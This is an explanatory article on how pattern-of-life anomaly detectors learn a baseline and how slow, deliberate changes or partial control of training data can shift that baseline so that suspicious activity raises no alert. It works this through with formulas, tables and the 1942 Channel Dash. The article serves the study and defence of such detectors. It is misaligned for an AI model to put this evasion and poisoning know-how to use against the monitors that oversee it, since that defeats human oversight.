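# Gradual baseline shifting against pattern-of-life anomaly detection

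## How pattern-of-life monitoring learns what is normal

Pattern-of-life monitoring records how a person, group, vehicle or military force ordinarily moves and communicates, so that departures from routine stand out. The "pattern of life" is the observed routine, such as a shift worker's commute, a weekly call to a supplier, or the number of ships that leave a naval base on a Tuesday. Analysts long tracked such routines by hand, but programs called anomaly detectors now do much of this tracking. These programs keep a numerical estimate of normal behaviour (the baseline), score each new observation by its distance from that estimate, and raise an alert when the score passes a set limit (the threshold).

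Pattern-of-life monitoring is appealing because an event can visibly change how people move even when the event itself is out of sight. *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022), an article from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, gives three examples: people flee a disaster while first responders move in, a closed road pushes traffic elsewhere, and civil unrest makes people put food and health before work and recreation.

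Because routines change, operators have to keep the baseline up to date with fresh observations of the people they are watching. This makes gradual baseline shifting possible: the watched group's behaviour changes in steps small enough to pass as normal, each step enters the baseline, and conduct that would once have raised an alert no longer does.

### From raw records to a score

The richest source on individuals is the location record of a phone, which private firms buy and sell. Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*, reported that a US government task force on "Havana syndrome", the unexplained illnesses of American officials abroad, had taken on Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking company that boasted it could pinpoint CIA and NSA staff. Large ships and most airliners broadcast their identity and position by radio. Analysts can use satellite images to count objects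 such as trucks in a yard or aircraft on an apron. Communications are harder to monitor. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a review for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, points out that encryption now hides the content of most messages and leaves only the metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Analysts can draw that record as a graph, with accounts as points and contacts as lines, and look for changes in its shape over time without reading the messages.

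Software then condenses the raw records into features, the measured quantities that the detector compares. Take an invented detector that watches a single truck depot, with one feature: the number of trucks that leave each day. It computes its baseline from the last 30 days, its update window. Over those days the average was 20 trucks and the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, was 4. The score of a new day with x trucks is

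|x − 20| / 4

and the threshold is 3. A day with 26 trucks scores 1.5 and passes. A day with 34 scores 3.5 and raises an alert. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, this threshold gives about one false positive a year, a false positive being an alert raised by harmless activity. A threshold of 2 would catch smaller surges, at a price of about 17 false positives a year.

Detectors for individual people work on the same principle with more features. *Modeling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty for Human Mobility and Anomaly Detection* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) converts GPS readings into events, each a stay of at least five minutes in one place. Each event has a start time, a duration, coordinates, a type of place (home, office, shop), a day of the week and a summary of the trip that led there. A neural network learns from weeks of these events by predicting a hidden one from those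 around it. For the numerical features, the score of a new event is the squared error of the prediction divided by twice the variance the network estimates for that person at that moment.

Dividing by the variance makes the same deviation score higher for a person whose routine varies less. If an office worker whose departure time usually varies by ten minutes leaves home an hour late, the score is 60² / (2 × 10²), or 18. The same delay scores 0.5 for a retiree whose departure time usually varies by an hour. The baseline therefore includes both the usual value and the normal amount of variation. Wen and colleagues also measure the distance between an event and its nearest neighbours in the training data, to catch behaviour unlike anything on record, and use the larger of the two measures.

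Other detectors score whole days. In *IBAD*, Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026) found that six daily templates describe most of the days in a large US travel survey, including the nine-to-five working day, the school day, the evening shift and the day at home. Each day is a blend of templates, such as 70% working day, 25% leisure and 5% at home, and the range of blends in a person's history defines what is normal for them. A day can therefore get a high anomaly score even if the person visits only familiar places.

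### Whose normal

An own-history baseline uses only the past behavior of the person or unit being monitored. If a nurse on permanent nights drives to the hospital at midnight, after a few weeks of data a midnight drive is normal for her and a midday one would be unusual. A group baseline combines data from many people or units. When every truck depot in a region goes quiet on a public holiday, comparing one depot with the others shows nothing unusual, whereas comparing it with its own history would show a sudden drop in traffic.

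Population baselines and individual baselines each fail in cases the other handles well. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BeSTAD*, illustrate the weakness of a population baseline with a night-shift health worker. Few people commute at midnight, so the detector may flag her for following her usual routine. Their program compares each person's recent weeks with that person's earlier weeks, looking at the mix of trip types, their order, their frequency and the appearance of new types.

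Newer systems combine a model of each person with a comparison to the crowd. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that learns a signature for each person and also takes in who else was at the same place at about the same time. Its performance was measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the true anomalies are nearer the top of a ranked list. On simulated data for Berlin, average precision fell by 71% when the training step that ties events to a person's signature was removed. The crowd comparison was useful for spotting visits that did not fit the place. It helped much less on simulated data for Atlanta, where people changed their behaviour but kept to their usual places and times. There, the tuning procedure switched the comparison off in four runs out of five.

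Gradual shifting depends on who supplies the baseline data. A watched group supplies all the data for a baseline built from its own history, but only a small share of the data for a group baseline.

### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of a population that is actually doing what the service is looking for. It is usually tiny, so false alarms tend to outnumber correct alerts even when the features are well designed.

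Suppose a service monitors one million phones, and the owners of 100 of them are preparing an operation, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector flags 80% of those 100 owners and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. This produces 80 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.8% of the alerts are true.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
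| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

The table overstates the detector's performance because it assumes an 80% detection rate in every row. In practice, raising the threshold reduces false positives but also makes the detector miss more true cases.

These counts are for a single round of scoring, but detectors score repeatedly. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for industrial plants, works this out for a program that makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. If the service in the example scored its million phones every morning at the 1% rate, it would face about ten thousand false alerts a day, which would take more than 1,600 hours to clear at ten minutes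 each. Voutaz remarks, in a passage on cyber defence, that false positives degrade the value of a system. Anyone who has to clear that many alerts has a strong motive to widen what counts as normal.

### HAYSTAC, the best documented public programme

Services do not publish how well their detectors perform. The fullest public record comes from HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), a research programme that IARPA opened to bids in May 2022. IARPA started the programme because there were no large movement records with known anomalies against which to check a detector's results. In the contest it set up, teams build a simulated population that follows daily routines. One group of teams inserts particular activities into the simulation, a second group tries to find them, and the organisers, who know what was inserted, score the results.

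The web page for IARPA's *HAYSTAC* programme sets two targets. Detectors should find 80% of the anomalous activity, and the teams that generate normal activity should produce movement that is only 10% detectable. The targets conflict by design and are meant to locate the boundary between movement that stands out and movement that does not. IARPA also presents this as a way to establish what privacy people can expect in a city full of sensors. IARPA says it will judge the systems on false alarms too, but the page gives no target for them. The table above suggests that a system with 80% detection can be useful or useless depending on its false alarm rate.

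The programme has narrowed since it began. The solicitation notice in SAM Daily (2022) planned for 48 months of work from about October 2022. ODNI, IARPA's parent office, announced in *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) that eight lead organisations had won contracts. In November 2026 IARPA's page gave the length as 44 months and listed two lead organisations, Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions. On that timetable the work should be at or near its end, but the page reports no results for either target.

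The public results come piecemeal from the contractors. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) reports a government-run test of the team's simulated movements in four environments against nine detectors. Most of the detectors fell short of the government's standard of a 40% detection rate. The team is reporting its own success at an early stage, and 40% is far from the final standard of 10%.

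More is known about the detecting side because of an open dataset, *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024), which simulates 200,000 residents of Los Angeles and was funded by IARPA. The first four weeks contain only normal behaviour and are used for training. In the next four, about 0.19% of the people and 0.02% of the individual stays are anomalous. Some anomalies happen once, while others recur, as when someone starts visiting a place every weekend instead of once a month. In one example, a simulated person who normally arrives at an elementary school at 7:30 a.m. instead leaves home before 2 a.m., spends eleven hours at a shop they have never visited before, and reaches the school in the afternoon. In the full calendar, the shop visit recurs at the same time of day.

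In the first results, none of the three neural networks that Stanford and colleagues adapted from bus and taxi research ranked people noticeably better than chance. A detector that ranks people at random has an average precision close to the base rate, here 0.0019. A simple statistical test of whether each person's rate of visits to each place had changed reached 0.0164, more than eight times chance, but its list would still consist overwhelmingly of harmless people.

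Xie and colleagues later reached 0.0096 on a sample of 6,000 people. At that base rate the sample holds only about a dozen anomalous people, so the score could easily have been different. They attribute the low score to their program flagging any large change of routine, whether or not the dataset labels it an anomaly. That would certainly happen with real people, but it is a less convincing explanation in a simulation whose ordinary residents are supposed to keep their habits.

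In 2026, Hsu and colleagues reported an average precision of 0.576 for people and 0.195 for single visits on NUMOSIM, compared with 0.146 and 0.078 for the best earlier method in their comparison. This is a large advance, but it may not fully carry over to a service watching for an operation it has never seen. Hsu and colleagues tuned the network for each dataset with training exercises matched to the kind of anomaly it contained, which such a service cannot do.

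Every NUMOSIM result has a more basic limit. The training weeks are clean by design, and normal residents' visit rates stay much the same from the first month to the second. Stanford and colleagues based their simple test on that steadiness.

### Drift, retraining and the dilemma

Normal behavior changes as people switch jobs, roads close, ports gain customers and seasons change. This causes what engineers call concept drift, in which the data, or what the data mean, change over time and a model fitted to the old data becomes less accurate. Voutaz explains that drift is hard to escape because every model learns from a sample collected over a fixed, finite period and is then applied to everything that comes after. He considers military and intelligence models typically exposed to the problem, and cites object detection in thermal surveillance images, which suffers badly as temperature and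 humidity change with the seasons. His review is a survey for general readers and contains no measurements of its own. He also calls for a comprehensive benchmark of drift in modern models because none exists, so there is no good public figure for how quickly a pattern-of-life baseline becomes outdated.

If the depot wins a new contract, its ordinary traffic might rise from 20 trucks a day to 30 with the same spread. If nobody updates the baseline, every day with more than 32 trucks still raises an alert, and that is now about 31% of days. False positives rise from one a year to two a week. If traffic instead falls to 10 trucks a day, the old baseline raises alerts on ordinary quiet days but misses a surge to 30, which is three times the new normal but scores only 2.5.

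Voutaz describes the usual remedy as retraining, which means fitting the model again with newly collected data. This can take a great deal of data and energy, but for the depot it takes almost none of either. Each night the oldest day drops out of the 30-day window and the newest goes in. A month after the contract starts, the window holds only the new traffic, the average is near 30, and false positives are back to about one a year.

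Thirty trucks a day move the average by the same amount whether they are serving a new customer or rehearsing for an operation. A person's baseline can shift in the same way. In NUMOSIM, a weekly visit to an unfamiliar shop counts as an anomaly because the program compares it with four earlier weeks that are known to be clean. An operator in the field has nobody to certify which weeks were clean, and must eventually retrain on the later weeks, which makes the visit part of the person's history.

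The operator has to choose between two kinds of failure. A fixed baseline raises more and more false alarms as normal behaviour changes, until analysts stop reading them or somebody loosens the threshold. A baseline that updates has to learn from new behaviour, including that of the people being monitored, who can shift it through their own actions.

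## How a slow change becomes part of the baseline

In February 1942, in what became known as the Channel Dash, three large German warships, the Scharnhorst, the Gneisenau and the Prinz Eugen, left the French port of Brest and sailed home through the English Channel, passing Dover around midday. British coastal radar might have given the ships away, so the Germans planned to jam it, but a sudden burst of heavy jamming would have been a warning. According to Byford's *‘Executive Fuller!’*, a study of the Royal Air Force's part in the affair, General Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's communications, made the jamming gradually longer and stronger over two weeks so that the radar operators would get used to it. On the day of the voyage, the jamming masked the ships. Some watch officers thought there was too much of it, but their colleagues dismissed them as scaremongers.

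Strong noise hides a ship's echo whether or not the operator expects noise. The slow build-up was meant instead to keep the operators from treating the noise as a sign that something was about to happen.

### How much the build-up explains

Byford calls the method highly effective. His source is a 1975 book by Peter Kemp, and other accounts disagree about the details. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) dates the start of low-power jamming to early February and says it grew slowly. The Canadian War Museum's *Electronic Warfare*, a caption to an exhibition image, describes a build-up of only three days and credits it with blinding the operators.

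Roskill's *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, does not mention a build-up. Roskill writes that the Germans had jammed the radar on and off for some weeks, and that when jamming began at about 9:20 a.m. on 12 February, nobody attached much importance to it until it became continuous an hour later. This is closer to what deception planners call conditioning, which means repeating an activity until the opponent stops treating it as a warning. The evidence that operators had got used to jamming is better than the evidence that it rose in careful steps, though both could be true. The three-day figure is hard to reconcile with any of the other accounts.

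The jamming also cannot explain most of the escape. The ships had been at sea for twelve to fourteen hours, depending on the account, when the general alarm went out at about 11:25. They did not come within range of the coastal radar until about 8:00. Before then, three night patrols by radar-equipped aircraft were supposed to find them, but these failed for reasons unrelated to the jamming. Off Brest, one aircraft turned back with a broken radar, and its eventual replacement made no contact. On the next patrol line the radar also failed, and nobody sent a replacement or told the admiral at Dover. Byford writes that a station commander recalled the third patrol early because he feared fog, while Roskill writes that it flew normally and the ships never came within its range.

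The British had other clues even in the morning. German fighters had been circling over the ships since dawn and showed up on radar from 8:25. Roskill explains that such plots were common and so attracted little notice. About 450 German rehearsal sorties over the previous three weeks may have helped to make them common, though Byford presents the flights purely as practice. A newer radar near Dover held a solid plot moving at 25 knots despite the jamming, but the British at first took it for air-sea rescue aircraft. Two Spitfire pilots flew over the warships at 10:42 and reported them only after landing, 27 minutes later.

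The jamming can therefore account for at most about three and a half hours, and the one stretch that Roskill links to habit lasted an hour. That hour might still have mattered. The first British bombers needed three hours to get ready, and Byford thinks that if they had attacked an hour earlier, some might have caught the Scharnhorst while she was stopped by a mine. But he doubts that the forces available could have stopped the squadron without extraordinary luck. The official board of inquiry blamed the late detection on the failed night patrols and the lack of a reconnaissance flight that morning.

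The NSA's *The Channel Dash* explains the British failure without mentioning jamming. It is not entirely reliable, since it says the British expected a run into the Atlantic. Roskill quotes the Admiralty's forecast of 2 February, which named the Channel as the most probable route. The British got the timing wrong, because they expected the ships to pass Dover in the dark.

### A detector that follows what it watches

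The radar operators' baseline was a habit of mind, and nobody can now measure how fast it moved. An invented detector shows the same process in numbers. It follows one quantity, the daily activity *x* of some unit, and keeps a baseline *b*. Each day it compares the two and sounds an alert if *x* exceeds *b* by more than 20. Then it moves the baseline a twentieth of the way towards the day's value:

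new *b* = *b* + 0.05 × (*x* − *b*)

The update fraction is 0.05. Activity has been steady at 100 for a long time, so the baseline is also 100. If activity jumps to 160 one day, the gap is 60 and the alert sounds.

Now let activity rise by 1 a day. On day 1 it is 101, the gap is 1, and the baseline moves up to 100.05. On day 2 it is 102 and the gap is 1.95. From one day to the next, the gap shrinks by 5% because the baseline has moved, and grows by 1 because activity has risen:

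next gap = 0.95 × gap + 1

The gap stops growing when the loss equals the gain, that is, when 0.05 × gap = 1. This gives a gap of 20. For any steady rise, the distance at which the baseline ends up trailing is

steady lag = slope / update fraction

If the gap starts at zero, it is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*t*) on day *t*, which approaches 20 but never reaches it. The system alerts only when the gap exceeds 20, so it never does.

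| Day | Activity | Baseline | Gap | Gap from an unchanged baseline of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 102.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 120 | 107.2 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 21 | 121 | 107.8 | 13.2 | 21 (alert) |
| 40 | 140 | 122.6 | 17.4 | 40 (alert) |
| 60 | 160 | 140.9 | 19.1 | 60 (alert) |

On day 60 activity is at 160, the same level that triggered the alert when activity jumped there suddenly. A detector with a baseline fixed at 100 would have raised an alert every day from day 21 onward.

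The baseline lags because it is a weighted average of past days, and the data in it are on average 1/0.05, or 20, days old. The detector is in effect comparing today with a smoothed level from 20 days ago, and the gap is the change since then. The data in the truck depot's 30-day window are 15.5 days old on average, so its baseline trails a steady rise by 15.5 days' worth of change.

A rise of 1 a day is the limiting case for this detector. If activity rises by 2 a day, the gap between activity and the baseline grows toward 40, and the alert sounds on day 14, when activity is 128. A smaller update fraction would catch slower rises. At 0.01, the gap for a rise of 1 a day grows toward 100, and the alert sounds on day 23.

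However, the smaller fraction prolongs false alerts when a change is abrupt and harmless. Suppose activity jumps from 100 to 160 because the unit has taken on new work, and stays there. With an update fraction of 0.05, the detector alerts every day for 22 days, until the baseline comes within 20 of the new level. With 0.01, this takes 110 days. An operator who has been through a few such episodes has good reason to prefer the faster update.

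Those 22 days also show that even a jump becomes normal if the detector keeps learning from days that set off alerts. If the operator left those days out of the update, the baseline would stay at 100 and the alert would continue until somebody dealt with it. This precaution does nothing against the rise of 1 a day, because no day sets off an alert and so none would be left out.

### What the example leaves out

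Real activity varies at random around its trend, so a rise has to be slower to go unnoticed than a calculation without noise suggests. If the standard deviation of daily activity is 5, a gap that averages 19 will often exceed the limit of 20 by chance, and by day 60 the alert would sound on more than four days in ten. If activity rises by half a unit a day, the baseline settles only 10 units behind and the gap would exceed the limit on about one day in forty, but activity would take 120 days to reach 160.

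Weekly cycles can make a larger difference. Many units are busy on Mondays and quiet on Sundays, so a designer might give each day of the week its own baseline. Each baseline then updates only once a week, so a rise of 1 a day becomes a rise of 7 per update, and the steady lag is 140. This detector would raise its first alert on day 22, a day later than with the unchanged baseline. It would also take about seven times as long to adapt to a harmless change.

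Most detectors use many features. If a program adds up the squared gaps across them, several small gaps can together trigger an alert that none would trigger alone. But the detector will miss a rise in something that no feature measures. A neural network can absorb a trend in much the same way when its operators retrain it on recent weeks, but it has no single number *b* to inspect and no formula for the lag.

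### When the range widens

The invented detector has a fixed margin of 20. Many real ones scale the margin to the normal amount of variation, so suspicious behaviour can also become acceptable when the range around the average grows, even if the average stays the same.

The truck depot had an average of 20 trucks a day, a standard deviation of 4 and a threshold of 3, so its upper limit was 32. Suppose a large customer starts collecting every other day, and the depot now alternates between 28 trucks and 12. Each of these days is 8 away from the average and scores 2, which is below the threshold. After a month the window holds only such days. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is 8 and the upper limit has moved to 44. A surge to 40 trucks, which would have scored 5 before the change, now scores 2.5 and is not flagged.

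A chart of the depot's average would show no change during that month. Widening can also build on itself, because a wider limit lets larger swings through, and those swings widen the limit again.

One extreme day can have the same effect without any gradual change. Suppose 60 trucks leave on a single day and the detector correctly raises an alert. An analyst finds a harmless explanation and leaves the day in the window. That one value doubles the standard deviation to about 8.2 and keeps the upper limit near 46 until the day drops out a month later. During that month, the detector can miss increases it would otherwise have flagged.

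A steady rise both moves the average and widens the range, because a window that covers a month of rising traffic contains low days and high ones. If the depot's traffic grows by 2 trucks a day, the score, leaving random variation aside, peaks at about 2.6 on day 9 and then falls, although the gap between the day's count and the average keeps growing. On day 30 the depot sends out 80 trucks, four times its old average, and the score is 1.7. With ordinary random variation added, the detector would probably raise about two alerts, almost always in the first two weeks, and then go quiet. An operator who put those alerts down to chance would get no more of them.

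Models of individual people can widen in the same way. If the punctual office worker in the example from Wen and colleagues' detector starts keeping irregular hours, and the operators retrain the network on data from those months, an hour's delay can get as low an anomaly score for her as for the retiree.

### Imitation, flooding and innocent drift

Gradual baseline shifting is a form of poisoning, which means influencing a model through its training data. Researchers who tested it on computer networks called it frog-boiling. It is easy to confuse with other ways a detector can miss something, which have different remedies.

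A group that imitates normal behaviour stays within what the baseline already allows. The invented detector accepts any activity up to 120 when its baseline is 100, so preparations that fit under that limit pass on the first day, without any change to the model. One way to distinguish imitation from baseline shifting is to score recent behaviour against a baseline from before the change. The slow rise to 160 then stands out, whereas successful imitation still looks ordinary. HAYSTAC's target, simulated movement that is only 10% detectable, concerns imitation, and the clean training weeks in NUMOSIM rule out baseline shifting. Good results on either would be weak evidence of how well a detector works when the watched group supplies its training data. A group can also combine the two methods, since a shifted baseline leaves more room for behaviour that looks ordinary.

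Flooding means setting off so many alerts that the important one gets lost. It acts on the people who read the alerts, and it is conspicuous, whereas the slow rise produces no alerts. Flooding can still affect the model through what those people do. If weary operators double the invented detector's margin from 20 to 40, a rise of 2 a day also passes unnoticed. If they leave the days that triggered alerts in a window like the depot's, those days widen the range. Roskill's account of the jamming is partly similar, since the British could see the interference clearly but had stopped attaching meaning to it. Repeated false alarms before a military attack exploit the same weakness.

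Innocent drift is the hardest to separate from a deliberate shift because the data can be identical. Suppose one unit's activity rises by 1 a day because business is good, and another's rises by 1 a day because somebody wants a high level to look routine. The detector receives the same 60 numbers from both and ends with the same baseline, and no calculation on those numbers can tell the two units apart.

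Detecting a slow rise does not by itself show that a unit is preparing an operation. If, for example, 1 unit in 10,000 is preparing one, and such units are no more likely than harmless ones to show a slow rise, the chance is still 1 in 10,000 after an analyst sees the rise. If they are ten times as likely to show it, the chance goes up to about 1 in 1,000. That is useful, but among units that show the rise, there are still about 999 harmless ones for every one preparing an operation.

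Evidence about the cause has to come from outside the series, such as an order book that accounts for the extra traffic, or neighbouring units growing at the same pace. It can also come from knowing what the observed object can do. When Squadron Leader Bill Igoe came on duty at Biggin Hill on the morning of the Channel Dash, he looked at plots that others had attributed to air-sea rescue. As the RAF tells it, he knew that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for aircraft, but about right for battleships. He telephoned a warning to his headquarters and sent two Spitfires to look.

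## How far a baseline can be moved

The hypothetical detector let activity climb from 100 to 160 without an alert, and another 60 days of the same daily steps would have brought it to 220, still without an alert. For one simple family of detectors, the furthest the baseline can be moved can be calculated exactly. It depends mainly on how much of the incoming data comes from the watched group.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived that answer for network security, where the detector monitors requests to a web server and the adversary is an intruder who can also send requests. The mathematics uses only distances between points, so it also applies to truck counts or departure times, as long as the detector works the same way.

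### A sphere around an average

Kloft and Laskov's detector turns each observation into a point, with one coordinate per feature. The baseline is the average of the stored points. The detector accepts a new point if it lies within a distance *r* of that average and raises an alert otherwise. New points enter the average only if accepted. The starting data contain nothing hostile, and *r* never changes.

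With a single feature, the sphere is an interval. The invented detector fits this description, with a radius of 20, if it also flags days more than 20 below the baseline and leaves all flagged days out of the update.

Kloft and Laskov measure movement in radii. The relative displacement after *i* new points is

*D* = (*c*ᵢ − *c*₀) · *a* / *r*

where *c*₀ is the starting baseline, *c*ᵢ is the current one, and *a* is an arrow of length one pointing from the starting baseline towards the behaviour that the adversary wants the detector to accept. The dot product keeps only movement in that direction. In the one-feature case, a baseline that has gone from 100 to 140 has a *D* of 2. A day at 160 then lies exactly on the edge and passes. It is three radii from where the baseline began, but the baseline has to cover only two of them.

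The proofs assume the worst case, where every hostile point lies as far out in the chosen direction as the detector accepts. A real group would rarely manage this, so the results are limits on what can happen and are little help in estimating what is likely.

### Long memory and short memory

Suppose first that every new observation comes from the adversary. The detector starts with *n* clean points and never discards anything. After *i* new points the average rests on *n* + *i* of them, so each arrival has less effect than the one before. The displacements add up to

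*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

The logarithm is the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*, which is slightly larger than the sum. Turned around, the formula gives the number of hostile points needed for a given displacement:

*i* ≥ *n* × (e^*D* − 1)

Nelson and Joseph had reached this result in 2006, and the same bound appears in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits Nelson and Joseph's paper and a 2005 work by Nelson with the first analysis of a detector of this kind. The bound looked reassuring because the effort needed to move the baseline grows exponentially with the distance.

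Kloft and Laskov then gave the detector a memory of fixed size. In their simplest version, each new point *x* moves the average by a constant fraction of the gap:

new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

This is the update rule of the invented detector, whose fraction of 0.05 corresponds to an *n* of 20. A hostile point one radius away now moves the baseline by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it, so

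*D* = *i*/*n*

With *r* = 20 and *n* = 20, that is one unit a day, the steepest steady rise the invented detector never flagged.

The table compares the two kinds of memory for *n* = 90.

| Displacement in radii | Hostile points needed if the detector keeps all history | Hostile points needed with a fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 155 | 90 |
| 2 | 575 | 180 |
| 3 | 1,718 | 270 |

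At one observation a day, moving the baseline from 100 to 140 takes about 19 months with full history and six months with a fixed memory. Over short distances, full history gives little extra protection because the exponential curve is almost straight at first. Behaviour just outside the permitted range is therefore about equally easy to bring inside it under either rule.

A long memory, like a small update fraction, slows adjustment to harmless change. With *n* = 90, the fixed-memory detector covers 90% of a lasting change in 206 days, while the detector that keeps everything needs 810. Once the latter has 1,000 days on file, it needs another 1,000 to cover half of the next such change. Kloft and Laskov conclude that keeping all history largely defeats the purpose of updating, and suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise. This only delays an attacker in proportion to the memory's size,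 so doubling *n* doubles the number of points the attacker needs.

The formula *i*/*n* also underestimates how far a plain moving window like the truck depot's can be moved. Kloft and Laskov say that this rule can be handled in a similar way, and the movement is indeed linear in the long run, but it is faster than the formula predicts. Early on, each update raises the average both by adding a high new day and by dropping a low old one. For *n* = 90, a step-by-step calculation gives a displacement of two radii after about 105 points, whereas the formula gives 180. From then on, the window can move by roughly two radii for every 90 points, which matches the earlier lag formula.

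Another rule is to discard the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the detector's older data. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 stored points and up to 500 hostile ones. The displacement still grew linearly, and the slope increased with the number of features. With many features, the baseline moved faster than under the simple rule.

Retraining at intervals also limits how fast an adversary can move the baseline. Barreno and colleagues show that a single retraining can shift the centre by at most one radius, however many points the adversary supplies, because every accepted point lies inside the old sphere and so must their average. Moving the centre two radii therefore takes at least two retrainings, but this result does not limit how far the centre can eventually move.

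### When others supply part of the data

Both formulas grow without limit because both are for an adversary who supplies all the new data. Barreno and colleagues also made this assumption, and suggested mixing in harmless data as an extension. Kloft and Laskov did this and got a completely different result.

In their model, each new point comes from the adversary with probability *v*, and otherwise from a harmless source whose average is the original baseline. Suppose the baseline has already moved by *D* radii. A hostile point pushes it on by 1/*n* of a radius, wherever it is. A harmless point lies, on average, *D* radii behind it and pulls it back by *D*/*n*. The expected movement per observation is

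*v* × 1/*n* − (1 − *v*) × *D*/*n*

The push stays constant while the pull grows with distance, much like a spring. They cancel when

*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attempt lasts. The full formula for its value after *i* observations, hostile and harmless together, is

expected *D* = [1 − (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*] × *v*/(1 − *v*)

The term in square brackets starts at 0 and rises gradually towards 1. The size of the memory appears only in that term, so it affects how soon the baseline stalls but not where it stalls. With *n* = 90 and *v* = 10%, the baseline has made half of its possible movement after about 69 observations and 90% after about 230.

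| Adversary's share of the data | Ceiling in radii | Where a baseline of 100 stalls, with a radius of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 100.2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 101.1 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 102.2 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 | 120 |
| 90% | 9 | 280 |
| 100% | none | never |

An assessor will usually want to know what share of the data an adversary must supply to move the baseline by *D*. Rearranging the formula gives a share of at least *D*/(1 + *D*). Barreno and colleagues cite an older theorem of the same form, by Kearns and Li (1993), about learning from examples that contain errors. In general, a learner can keep its error rate below *ε* only if the hostile share of the data is less than *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

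The ceiling applies to the expected displacement, so with a short memory a single attempt could drift well past it for a while. For *n* = 90 and *v* = 10%, the ceiling is only 0.11 radii, and Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of about 0.08. With *n* = 1,000, the allowed standard deviation falls to about 0.025. In their simulation, which used a memory of 100,000 points and a hostile share of 5%, the average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve.

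### Why the detector must go on accepting harmless data

Harmless data can pull the baseline back only if the detector accepts them. Once the baseline has reached 120, the hypothetical detector accepts activity from 100 to 140. About half of all ordinary days fall below that range, so the detector flags them and leaves them out of the average. As the baseline rises, fewer harmless points remain to offset the hostile ones, and it can keep rising indefinitely.

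The lower rows of the table therefore make the detector look safer than it is. If ordinary days scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the pull is strongest when the baseline is between 114 and 115, and weakens after that. A hostile share of about 36% is enough to move the baseline past this point, after which it has no upper limit. For that share, the simple formula gives a limit of 111.

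Kloft and Laskov deal with this by capping the false-positive rate. If it exceeds a limit *α*, the detector goes back to a safe earlier baseline, and in the 2010 version of Kloft and Laskov's paper it also switches off updates for a time. With this protection the ceiling becomes

expected *D* ≤ (*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *α*))

which turns back into *v*/(1 − *v*) when *α* is zero. For a hostile share of 10%, the ceiling is 0.111 radii with no tolerated false positives, 0.117 if the cap is 0.5%, and 0.170 if it is 5%. A tight cap costs almost nothing in security. A loose one, of the kind that overworked analysts drift towards, gives away a good deal.

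The proof also requires that harmless data scatter evenly on both sides of the baseline along the direction of the shift. A harder practical problem is that someone has to know which rejected points were harmless. Kloft and Laskov could measure the false-positive rate in their experiments because they had 500 requests they knew to be clean. An intelligence service seldom has a group of people it can safely assume are innocent, and if it assumes wrongly, it will miscalculate its false-positive rate.

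### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of traffic recorded at FIRST, a Fraunhofer research institute. They drew a random sample of 2,950 requests from the 145,069 in the recording. For hostile data they used 69 examples of 20 known attacks on web software, taken from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers. They represented each request by how often every possible three-byte sequence appeared in it.

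Kloft and Laskov began with an intruder who controls all new data, and used the rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one. The detector held 250 requests, with a radius that rejected 0.1% of its training data. For each of the 20 attacks, the intruder succeeded after sending between 2% and 35% as many requests as the detector stored. The baseline moved about half as fast as *i*/*n*, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to having to approximate the ideal hostile points with real requests.

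For an intruder with partial control, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each attack lay outside a sphere based on 1,000 clean requests, then calculated the share of traffic the intruder would need to control. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, and the shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 attacks needed more than 13%. In their text, Kloft and Laskov give a looser range of 5 to 20% and note that such volumes could be prohibitively expensive on a busy site.

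These shares are calculated from the formula, so they cannot confirm it. Kloft and Laskov confirmed it by simulating two attacks, choosing the hardest case and the easiest.

| Attack | Predicted share needed | Failed at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one furthest from normal traffic, on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| The one closest to normal traffic, on the WebAdmin program | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

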